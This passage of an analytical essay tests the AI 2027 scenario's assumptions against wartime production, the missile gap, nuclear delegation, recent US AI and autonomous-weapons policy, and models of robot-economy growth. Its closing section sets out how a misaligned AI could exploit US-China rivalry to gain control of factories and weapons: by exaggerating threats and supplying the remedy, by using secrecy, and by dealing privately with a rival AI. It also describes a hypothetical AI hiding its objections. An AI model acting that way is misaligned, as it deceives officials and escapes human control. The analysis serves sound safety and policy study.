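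Both sides can find support in AI 2027's two endings. In the race ending, America refuses to pause, keeps its lead and is destroyed by its own AI, which is an argument against racing. But in the slowdown ending, America races again with a safer AI, and the Chinese government falls. A reader who wanted to beat China could conclude that the United States should fix alignment quickly and then resume racing. AI 2040 partly answers Huang's complaint about missing choices by including a negotiated deal, but it came out more than a year after AI 2027.

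Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018, before AI 2027 was published, that describing AI as a race for strategic advantage could encourage people to neglect safety, even if no real race was under way. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks something similar is happening now. *The A.I. Cold War*, published by the institute, quotes her as saying that the idea of an arms race with China serves to justify policies that help the technology industry and to avoid scrutiny of military AI.

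If Khlaaf is right, exaggerated claims about a race could help bring about the handover. An AI that wanted control of weapons production could repeat a warning that officials had heard for years from companies, generals and politicians, so the officials would have little reason to find it suspicious.

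## What governments have given up under military threat

Governments had to decide what to give up for military strength long before AI, and their decisions offer a check on the predictions in AI 2027 about what governments will do. A government can waive regulation, so that whoever is building faces fewer permits, taxes or lawsuits. It can delegate production, letting somebody else decide how to design and make what it needs. It can also delegate command, letting somebody else decide when to use force. A government can usually reverse the first two decisions, but once it has delegated command, its orders may no longer be obeyed.

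### American factories in the Second World War

In May 1940, as German armies overran France, President Franklin Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft a year. American factories built about 6,000 that year, 19,000 in 1941, 48,000 in 1942, 86,000 in 1943 and 96,000 in 1944.

American carmakers kept making civilian cars despite the threat from Germany. In 1941, with most of Europe occupied, they made more than three million, because people were buying them and no company wanted to give up its customers. The union leader Walter Reuther had proposed using their factories' spare capacity to build 500 planes a day, but the companies turned him down. The government didn't stop civilian car production until February 1942, two months after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. Since the governments in AI 2027 are at peace when they create their zones, 1940 and 1941 are a closer comparison than the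 years after Pearl Harbor. In 1940 and 1941 the threat led to new factories, but most owners of existing ones carried on as before.

New factories also took time. Ford broke ground at Willow Run in the spring of 1941 and built only 56 bombers there in 1942. The plant reached one bomber an hour in 1944.

The government waived some important rules to speed things up. Military buyers no longer had to invite competing bids, companies could write off a new plant against tax over five years, and the Justice Department postponed antitrust cases that might disrupt production. But the government added far more rules than it removed. The War Production Board could forbid a company to make a product, and from 1943 it decided who got steel, copper and aluminium. Other agencies fixed prices, rationed goods and recovered excessive profits.

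The government also owned much of what it paid for. It financed about two-thirds of the new industrial plant built during the war, often through the Defense Plant Corporation, a public body that built factories and leased them to companies to run. By 1945 it owned nearly all of the country's capacity to make synthetic rubber and most of its capacity to make aircraft. In *Destructive Creation* (2016), the historian Mark Wilson describes how much business leaders resented this, even as they profited from it.

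Officials used their powers. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, the chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office for defying an order about his workers' union. A Senate committee under Harry Truman toured the war plants looking for waste and fraud. It found that a Wright Aeronautical factory in Ohio was selling the Army defective aircraft engines and that Army inspectors had let it happen. When the war ended, the government cancelled its contracts and sold most of the plants. Willow Run went to a new car company, Kaiser-Frazer.

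The government delegated wartime production almost completely, in the sense that Ford's engineers decided how to build a bomber and few generals knew enough to tell them how. It could take that risk because it could see whether the bombers flew, and because Ford needed its money and had to obey its courts. An AI that ran its own mines and power stations would eventually need neither the government's money nor its permission. The wartime record therefore supports the part of AI 2027 in which governments hand industry to whoever can build fastest, but it contains no example of a government doing so without keeping a way to take the factories back.

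### The missile gap

The second case tests whether officials will arm against a threat that doesn't exist. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. A month later the Gaither committee, a panel appointed by President Dwight Eisenhower, warned that American bombers might soon be vulnerable to a surprise missile attack. It proposed about $44 billion of extra spending over five years, mostly on weapons and fallout shelters.

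American intelligence agencies then tried to estimate how many intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) the Soviet Union would have. Their declassified estimates fell steeply:

| Date of the estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| August 1958 | 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers already in place |

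The Soviet Union actually had about four operational ICBM launchers in 1961, while the United States had dozens of ICBMs, as well as missiles on submarines.

The early estimates were so wrong because analysts had no pictures of most of the places where missiles might be. They worked out how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would want roughly that many. But the first Soviet ICBM was huge, expensive and slow to fuel, so Moscow built very few and waited for a better one.

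Several people gained from the mistake. In 1960 the Air Force, which would operate most of the American missiles, gave the highest estimate, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Senator Stuart Symington got still higher figures from a former aide who had become an executive at Convair, which made the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap. Even the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. Most of these people probably believed what they were saying, or at least had no way of knowing it was false.

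Better evidence slowly corrected the error. U-2 spy planes photographed parts of the Soviet Union from 1956, and the pictures showed no large missile force, which made Eisenhower sceptical of a missile gap. He resisted much of what the Gaither committee wanted but couldn't explain why in public without revealing the flights. The flights ended in May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2. The first successful Corona spy satellite flew that August and photographed more Soviet territory in a day than all the U-2 flights had. In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, but the White House disowned the remark. The official estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply seven months later.

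America went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The imaginary missile gap was only one cause, since the Air Force had wanted many more and McNamara thought Congress wouldn't accept far fewer. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962 and overtook the American total of ICBMs around the end of the decade. Roughly the same thing happens in Richardson's equations when one country's adviser exaggerates a threat. The other country responds to the real weapons built because of the warning, and its response makes the warning start to look reasonable.

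#### Who could fire the weapons

The same years provide the best evidence that fear can lead governments to loosen control over weapons. A Soviet missile could reach Washington in about half an hour and kill the President before he gave an order. In 1957 Eisenhower secretly approved a policy that let some senior commanders use nuclear weapons if the country was under attack and they couldn't reach him, and detailed instructions followed in 1959. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned him that a subordinate commander "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy's government began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962, although some of the delegated authority survived.

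The Soviet Union came closer to giving command to a machine. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes Perimeter, a system completed in the 1980s that could transmit launch orders if a nuclear strike had destroyed the leadership. Soviet designers considered making it fully automatic but instead left the final decision to a few officers in a bunker.

Both governments feared losing the ability to retaliate, so they gave some control to people they had trained and could dismiss. That control applied only in one desperate situation, and the governments kept peacetime decisions for themselves. Agent-5's role in AI 2027 is much broader, since it plans strategy and analyses intelligence every day.

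### American land and permits

American policy since 2025 is good evidence that a government will waive rules for AI in peacetime. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*, contrasts an American electricity supply that has stagnated since the 1970s with China's rapid expansion of its grid. The plan recommends faster permits for datacenters, power plants and chip factories, and federal land to build them on.

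On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order to carry out part of this. It covers datacenter projects that need more than 100 megawatts of new power or at least $500 million of investment, along with the power lines and equipment that serve them. It directs agencies to exempt these projects from full environmental review where the law allows, and to offer sites on federal land, including military bases. The Energy Department chose four of its sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which the government built in secret to enrich uranium for the first atomic bombs.

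The order's statement of purpose mentions national security, prosperity and scientific leadership, but not China by name. Six days before leaving office, President Biden had signed an order that also offered federal land for AI datacenters, with more conditions about clean energy. Two presidents who agreed on little else both offered land, which suggests strong pressure to build. It is unclear how much of that pressure came from rivalry with China, because the companies wanted land and electricity anyway and had hundreds of billions of dollars to spend.

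These sites resemble AI 2027's special economic zones only in that builders face fewer obstacles there. Companies plan and run the sites, and most ordinary law still applies.

### The Pentagon's strategy for AI

The Pentagon has gone further in setting aside its own procedures. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. The strategy (Department of War, 2026) describes military AI as a race and an "arms race", the term Scharre rejects, and refers to adversaries without naming China.

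Hegseth wanted soldiers to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He may have meant agreement among officials rather than AI that shares its makers' goals, but either way he was telling the people who check new systems that delay was the greater risk.

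One of the strategy's seven leading projects, Agent Network, would use AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target. Another, Swarm Forge, looks for new ways to use AI in combat. Both bring AI closer to command, though Hegseth describes Agent Network as decision support.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone activates it, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive allows such weapons but requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An officer can meet this requirement by deciding where, when and why to release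 the weapon, even if nobody approves each target.

Three senior officials must approve a weapon before development and again before it enters service. The deputy secretary can waive this review in a case of "urgent military need", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon introduced the original directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet had to go through the review.

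According to President Trump, competition is now changing the rules. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, he complained that competitors were deploying autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". He told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. But he also required that people be able to monitor and correct military AI, and he defined the chain of command as a succession of individuals. A government that followed the memorandum strictly could not let Agent-5 make the final decisions.

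The Pentagon might not follow the memorandum exactly. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that updating the directive too quickly could endanger American troops and allies. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect them if the Pentagon shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) pointed out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people disagreed about what "autonomous weapons" meant. Congress has some say because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to explain any change to the directive within 30 days.

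The armed forces are reorganising around these weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the services. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). His officials plan to have the command operating by October 2027, the month when AI 2027 splits into its two endings.

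*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) gives the timetable for the new command. The Pentagon will consult Congress about the command's special powers by the end of December and send the President its choice of commander, a four-star officer, by 7 January. If Congress doesn't act, the officials wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This is an example of a government in a hurry bypassing its usual procedures, but the authority would pass from one person to another. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers, and nothing in the published plans would put software in charge of it.

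### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in 2026 tested how the American government reacts when someone tries to limit what it may delegate to AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had worked with defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military customers allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

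That autumn the Pentagon asked for a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons, where a mistake could be very grave. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives an undisputed account of a meeting on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the military supply chain and cut it off from government work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

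The second threat involves a power similar to the one AI 2027's President uses to take computing resources from OpenBrain's competitors. It also seems inconsistent with the first threat, because Hegseth was proposing to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it. In August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism and had no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. But in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026),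 the majority accepted that Claude's built-in restrictions and the contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Lin's ruling, in a separate case about a parallel designation, remained in effect.

The dispute can support either side of the argument about the handover. Officials care about who is in charge. In a post quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the Justice Department's Todd Blanche wrote that the President and the Pentagon control military operations, not "a tech company". Officials who feel so strongly about a supplier's contract seem unlikely to put the supplier's software in charge of an army.

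On the other hand, the Pentagon was defending its freedom to use AI for lethal autonomous warfare whenever the law allowed, against the advice of the people who built it. It was not necessarily about to do so, and the Congressional Research Service noted in April that no advanced commercial model was publicly known to be operating inside an autonomous weapon. But the Pentagon treated an open refusal as a reason for distrust, and by that standard an AI like Agent-5, which hides its objections, would look more trustworthy than Claude.

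Trump's June memorandum requires that no company be able to disable or alter, without the government's approval, an AI that the armed forces depend on. This protects soldiers if a supplier changes its mind in the middle of a war. But if such an AI turned out to be dangerous, its developer couldn't switch it off without approval, and the government would have to notice the problem itself.

### Robots in China

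China's government has done more than America's to promote robots, mostly for economic reasons. *Embodied AI* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025) identifies five aims in Chinese writing on AI that acts in the physical world: speeding up growth, replacing workers in an ageing population, strengthening the military, making other countries dependent on Chinese machines, and reaching human-level AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence* traces the campaign to an industrial plan from 2015, when China depended on foreign suppliers for important robot parts, and notes that Beijing was calling for self-sufficiency before the first Trump administration imposed export controls.

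China's central government started an $8.2 billion AI investment fund in 2025, and the city of Beijing has a 15-year fund for AI and robotics worth about $14 billion. Guangdong offers up to $14 million for an approved project, Suzhou offers up to $28 million for a research institute, and Zhejiang pays 15% of the price of a household robot. Provinces compete so hard to produce the next leading robot company that they may waste much of this money, as they did with electric cars.

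Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer compare China's robot policy to the special economic zones of the 1980s, when Deng Xiaoping let cities such as Shenzhen experiment with markets before the rest of the country copied what worked. Local governments now run pilot schemes for robots, and carmakers such as NIO and Geely let robot companies test their machines in working factories. A government used to such trials would find it easy to approve an AI-run zone as another one. But in the existing schemes, local officials choose what to fund and company managers run the factories, and nobody has put an AI in charge of central planning.

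Chinese military writers are more adventurous. *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, has described future robots that would observe a battlefield, decide and act for themselves, serving as both commander and fighter rather than just carrying out orders. These robots are imagined, not deployed, and they would make decisions within a battle rather than control the army.

### Whether America could pause

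In Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), the Vice President gave the clearest public answer from a senior American official on whether rivalry with China would rule out caution. He doubted that America could pause AI development because China might not. That reason would be much weaker if American inspectors could confirm that China had stopped, and he didn't say that the economic benefits were too great to give up. The interview is some evidence that rivalry is decisive, but only for the decision whether to pause development, since he wasn't asked about factories or weapons.

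The public seems more willing to wait. In a Gallup survey of about 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9% preferred faster development. A year earlier, the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that half the voters it polled wanted America to use its lead to enforce safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted to build very powerful AI as fast as possible to get decisively ahead of China.

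Such answers depend on the wording, and "restrictions and testing" is easy to support when the question doesn't mention possible drawbacks. A poll that began with a credible report of new Chinese weapons might get very different answers. Governments also don't have to follow public opinion. In AI 2027, most Americans want to negotiate when China offers a pause, but the President refuses.

Tabletop games at least make people choose under pressure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, draws on 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, held over four years. Players act as governments and AI companies, decide what to research and how to treat their rivals, and see the consequences as AI becomes more powerful. Races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players repeatedly reached international agreements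 but often found them hard to keep. These results match those of the AI 2027 team's own games fairly well, and come mostly from different people.

The paper's evidence is still weak. It comes from the facilitators' observations rather than a controlled experiment, and it doesn't show how often players would have held back without a rival. The facilitators also designed the game around an AI race, so players who raced were partly following the rules.

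Max Lamparth and colleagues ran a more controlled study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), in which 214 national security experts worked in teams through a fictional crisis between America and China. The researchers also gave the crisis to language models playing such teams. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed noticeably on particular actions, and the researchers advised governments to be careful about giving such systems autonomy or following their strategic advice. The study is useful evidence about whether governments should delegate command, but it doesn't show whether they would.

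### Which of the three acts the record supports

Waiving regulation has the most historical support. American governments did it in wartime and are doing it now, and the Pentagon's board for removing barriers exists only for this purpose. Each time, officials cited fear of a rival, usually along with the hope of getting richer, so we can't tell from the record whether fear was necessary.

The evidence on delegating production is mixed. Governments have readily let outsiders run factories, but in the 1940s the US government owned many of the plants, rationed their materials and could remove a company chairman who disobeyed. For the AI 2027 scenario to happen, it would have to give up these powers, or keep them formally but lose the ability to use them.

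There is no historical precedent for delegating command to an AI on anything like the scale of AI 2027. The nearest cases are Eisenhower's instructions to his generals and weapons that choose their own targets within limits set by an officer. These cases show that leaders give up some control when they fear they will act too slowly, and an AI that fights faster than people would make that fear much worse.

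This offers limited reassurance about AI, because officials have guarded their authority against rivals they could recognise, such as a stubborn businessman or a company with a list of conditions. An AI adviser could come to control decisions without holding any formal position. A general who signs everything it recommends is still in command under every rule in the Pentagon's directive.

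## How fast robot factories could multiply, and what caution would cost

When economies grow by 3% a year, a government that delays growth for a year falls about 3% behind a rival that doesn't, but when they double every year, the same delay leaves its economy half the size of the rival's. So the argument that rivalry forces governments to drop their rules depends on robot factories multiplying quickly.

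Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if the United States gave up automated production and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. He thinks fast growth would discourage caution even without a foreign rival, because if one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to neighbouring states, which would collect the profits.

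### From car factories to a million robots a month

AI 2027 estimates that a tenth of American car factories could make 100,000 robots a month. The figure is based on the country's output of about a million cars a month and the assumption that a robot takes up about as much factory capacity as a car. That assumption seems reasonable because, according to Binder, a humanoid robot needs roughly the same kinds of parts as a car and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if companies make it in similar numbers.

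The next step is harder to justify. In the slowdown ending, the forecast rises from 100,000 robots a month in February 2028 to a million a month by the middle of the year. That is tenfold growth in about five months, or a doubling roughly every six weeks. Robots that build robot factories can't explain this, because the scenario gives them a doubling time of about a year. Most of the increase must come from converting more factories, and some from counting smaller machines as robots. If every robot needed as much capacity as a car, making a million a month would take every car factory in the country.

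The timetable therefore depends on the AI Futures Project's guess that AI could convert factories about five times faster than wartime managers did. Willow Run took about three years to reach a bomber an hour, which would be about seven months at five times the speed. This roughly matches the race ending, where the zones appear around the middle of 2028 and make a million robots a month by December.

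As a modern example of fast building, the scenario cites Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's remark that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest datacenters in about a tenth of the usual time. The team takes this with "a massive grain of salt". Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives 122 days for that datacenter, Colossus, compared with a more typical one to two years. That is three to six times faster, so a fivefold speedup has been achieved at least once.

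But Colossus was a single project. One company can pay to get its equipment first, whereas hundreds of factories converting at once would all need the same machine tools. Bigger projects also tend to take longer. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion datacenter, which will use several times as much power as Colossus, to take four or five years.

### Why the scenario has robots doubling every year

The doubling time of a year comes partly from comparing the weight of a car factory with the weight of the cars it makes. Tesla's factory in Shanghai can make 750,000 cars a year, which weigh 1.5 million tons at about two tons each. The AI Futures Project estimates the factory's weight from that of the Empire State Building, which weighs 365,000 tons and has about three-fifths as much floor space. At the same weight per square foot, the factory would weigh about 600,000 tons, but it probably weighs less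 because it doesn't have to support a hundred storeys. It therefore produces its own weight in cars in five months or less, and the team allows a year for a robot economy to reproduce itself.

The comparison leaves out most of what a car factory depends on. Tesla's workers use steel, batteries, chips and electricity that other companies produce. A robot economy that had to supply itself would need to double all of those too. A ton of cars is also easier to make than a ton of precision machine tools. The allowance of a year covers some of this, but we can't tell from the weights whether it covers enough.

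The later part of the race ending requires robot production to grow faster than doubling once a year. If the zones make a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and double their output over the next year, they will make about 17 million robots in 2029. That is hardly enough to fill the zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030, as happens in the story. The team expects growth to accelerate. It compares the robot economy to insects and algae, which can double in weeks or hours, and describes economic growth becoming about 30 times faster over a few years. The world economy now doubles roughly every 20 years, so at that pace it would double in seven or eight months.

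### Forethought's three stages

Forethought divides the same process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, watching them through phones or other sensors. In the second, robots replace the workers and can build more robots without them. In the third, very small machines build almost anything that physics allows. AI 2027's zones begin in the first stage, with Agent-5 instructing people through their phones, and are well into the second by 2029.

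Forethought estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold over a few years. AI might make each worker twice as productive and each firm three times as productive, and people who lost office jobs to AI might double the number of manual workers. In AI 2027, robot production grows tenfold in about five months, although increasing the output of one product is much easier than increasing all physical output.

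The tenfold estimate looks high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* (2026), Binder uses American data showing that a factory near the top of its industry produces about 50% more than the average one from the same inputs. Only about a third of that gap comes from things AI could supply, such as better management. By those figures, running every factory well would raise output by roughly 15% rather than treble it. The two estimates measure productivity differently, but that doesn't explain such a large disagreement.

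For the second stage, Forethought estimates the doubling time in two ways:

- American manufacturers own buildings and equipment worth about twice the value they add in a year, so they would take about two years to reproduce them. Better management by AI might reduce this to a year or less.
- A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would pay for itself in five months. But the robots would also have to build new factories, very quickly, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Not having to pay human engineers and managers brings it back to about a year.

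The group calls this a rough research note and is tentative about its conclusions. It estimates a doubling time of about a year in the main text, but "a few years" at one point in an appendix. Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. It also extends the trend in manufacturing costs until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The middle version of this calculation gives a doubling time of a few hours, and the most aggressive gives less than a second, so cost trends aren't reliable that far ahead.

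### An estimate from industrial accounts

Binder uses much better data. The US government publishes tables of what each industry buys from every other, and of the buildings and equipment each one owns. Binder takes the 2017 tables, which cover 402 industries, imagines every worker replaced with robots and computers, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything. He assumes that AI can do any job a person can, but that there is no superintelligence or other new technology.

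If $100 of machines and buildings could produce about $70 of new ones a year, after replacing whatever wore out, and each new machine went straight to work, the total would double in about a year. Binder finds roughly this rate for the American economy, and tables for other rich countries give similar results. With construction delays, the doubling time is still well under two years. With half the output going to consumers, it is about 20 months.

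But these figures describe an economy that already consists mostly of machinery, metals, energy and construction. Today's American economy produces mainly consumer goods and services, and has few of the machine tools it would need to make robots. Binder therefore models the transition separately, combining the industries into 71 sectors. He treats energy production as the best guide to the size of the economy because everything needs energy. It takes about four years to double and about two more to double again, a slow pace because power stations need so much equipment. Machinery and metals grow much faster, and robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

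In this model, dismantling existing buildings and machines for reuse shortens the first doubling by a few months at most. People still need most of what the country already has, and much of the rest is housing, which is no use for making robots. This is a problem for AI 2027, which relies heavily on converting what already exists. Converted car factories could supply the first million robots, but someone would still have to build the power stations to run everything the robots made.

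AI 2027's doubling time of one year is compatible with Binder's first doubling of four years, because AI 2027 is describing the robot economy while Binder is describing the whole country's. A robot economy that began at 1% of the size of the American economy and doubled every year would take between six and seven years to match it. Investment from outside could shorten this considerably.

*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* estimates how much faster growth could be if factories no longer had to suit human workers and wages. They could drop offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs, and use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year. They could also return to methods from 1947, which needed more labour but less equipment. Together these changes reduce the central estimate to between four and eight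 months.

This estimate is less reliable than the earlier ones. The AI model Claude supplied the figures for how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become, and no measurements support them. The faster cases also assume that factories spend no time waiting for regulators, so a government that kept its rules should expect slower growth, even with the same robots.

### Robots now, and what is scarce

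The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, puts the number of robots in the world's factories at 5 million in 2025 (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*). The total grew 9% in a year, with more than 600,000 new robots, and at that rate it doubles about every eight years. AI 2027's American zones would make 5 million robots in five months.

China installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese companies made 195,000 of them. The United States installed about 38,000, including 13,500 in the car industry, according to IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). IFR expects Chinese installations to grow by 5–10% a year until 2029. That is far slower than an industrial explosion, but IFR assumes ordinary business conditions.

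Most of these machines are arms that repeat one task. Humanoid robots are much rarer. Companies had made fewer than 100,000 in total when Forethought published its note in May 2025. But they are already fairly cheap. Binder reports that a child-sized model from the Chinese company Unitree costs about $13,500, and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. Their main shortcoming is that they aren't intelligent enough to do a worker's job.

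If AI supplied that, the main shortages at first would probably be of machine tools, construction capacity and electricity. Minerals matter less, since mining is only about 1% of output in Binder's figures and could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is an exception because cheap reserves would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Replacing fossil fuels with solar, batteries and nuclear power at today's costs would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

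Some delays come from physical processes and others from queues. Concrete has to harden, and an advanced chip takes about three months to pass through a factory. A large transformer also takes about three months to make, but a buyer may wait years for one because so many others ordered first. A government could give its zones priority in that queue, as the War Production Board did with steel. It can't give everyone priority, so somebody would have to build more transformer factories.

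Robots may also be unable to do some jobs, but Binder argues that this would matter less than people expect. If humans still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This assumes that people can learn the remaining task and are willing to move to where the factories are.

### What rules would cost

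Suppose two countries start with robot economies of the same size. One drops its rules and doubles its robot economy every 12 months, reaching 8 times the starting size after three years. The other keeps rules that slow its growth. If its doubling time is 18 months, it reaches 4 times the starting size in the same period, which is half its rival's size. If its doubling time is 24 months, it reaches about 2.8 times the starting size, or about a third of its rival's size.

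A formula from *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* shows how strict the rules would have to be. If an economy would grow at a rate a without delays, but each new factory stands idle for L years before it can start work, the actual growth rate g satisfies:

g × e^(gL) = a

For an economy that would double every year without delays, a is about 0.69. Delaying every factory by ten and a half months lengthens the doubling time to 18 months, and delaying every factory by two years lengthens it to 24 months. The table compares these rules with a single delay at the start, after which growth continues at full speed.

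| Policy | Size after three years | Size after six years |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 8 | 64 |
| One delay of three months | 6.7 | 54 |
| One delay of a year | 4 | 32 |
| Every factory waits ten and a half months | 4 | 16 |
| Every factory waits two years | 2.8 | 8 |

A single delay leaves a country behind its rival by the same proportion forever. If a government spent three months checking its AI before opening any zones, for example, its country would end up about 16% behind. Kokotajlo thinks a careful president might accept this kind of delay. If the government made each factory wait for its own approval, the country would fall further behind each year and lose far more, even if no single wait seemed very long.

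The design of the rules therefore matters at least as much as their strictness. Waiting slows growth this much only when finished buildings and machines stand idle. If companies could get sites approved two years before they needed them, or if inspectors worked during construction, the same checks would cause much less delay. Approving a factory design once would also take less time than examining every copy. A government could do all of this without letting AI do the planning.

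Consumption also slows growth. By Binder's estimate, an economy that gave half its output to consumers would double every 20 months, so after three years it would be about 3.5 times its original size. That would slow growth more than making every factory wait ten and a half months. A country that kept its rules but consumed less could therefore keep up with one that dropped its rules and consumed more. Binder expects competition to push countries towards reinvesting most of what they make, but they would have some choice about what to give up.

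The slow start also gives governments some time. If an economy needs four years for its first doubling, a country that begins a year late will at first have about 84% of its rival's output. The gap widens later, as growth speeds up. If the two governments noticed the gap opening, they could still negotiate limits on both countries, as they do in AI 2040. They would have less time if they were comparing weapons rather than total output, because robots and machinery grow faster than the economy as a whole.

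### When a larger robot economy would not win a war

Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and in a long war fought with drones and artillery shells, twice as many factories would be a great advantage. But a country's industry grows fastest when it makes machine tools and power stations instead of weapons. Suppose the faster-growing country has 8 units of industry and puts 10% into weapons, while the slower one has 4 and puts in 30%. The slower country then makes 1.2 units of weapons a year, compared with 0.8 for the faster one. The faster country could switch to weapons later, but converting its factories would take time, and its rival might notice.

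Building the most dangerous weapons in AI 2027 doesn't require a huge economy. A country with half its rival's industry could still build a few thousand undersea drones to hunt submarines. It would be at a disadvantage only if it couldn't design them or a defence against them. Designing either depends mainly on having better AI, so a government could keep strict rules for robot factories without necessarily falling behind on the most dangerous weapons.

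The starting point also matters, because China now installs about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. If robot production began in that proportion, and America's doubled every 12 months while China's doubled every 18, America would need nearly ten years to catch up. Converting car factories wouldn't remove the disadvantage, since China builds about three times as many vehicles. America might still win with better AI or more computing power, but waiving its rules would do little on its own to close China's manufacturing lead. By the same figures, China could be fairly cautious about factories without quickly losing that lead.

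Nuclear weapons make industrial size matter even less. A country with a third of its rival's industry can destroy that rival's cities as long as some of its missiles would get through. Size also doesn't help a government that has lost control of its robots, as the American government has in the race ending.

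## How a misaligned AI could exploit two rival powers

In AI 2027, American officials who fear China give Agent-5 most of what it wants, so it never has to defeat their government. A misaligned AI could exploit such a rivalry in at least four ways. It could exaggerate the threat and offer the remedy, use secrecy to keep critics out, use each government's concessions to justify the other's, or make a private deal with the rival's AI. All four happen in the scenario, but they need different conditions and would leave different evidence.

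### Exaggerating the threat and supplying the remedy

Agent-5 warns about Chinese weapons and offers to build weapons to counter them. Human suppliers with contracts to gain have done much the same, as when an executive at a missile manufacturer gave Senator Symington high estimates of the missile gap. Agent-5's offer, if accepted, would give it control of the factories.

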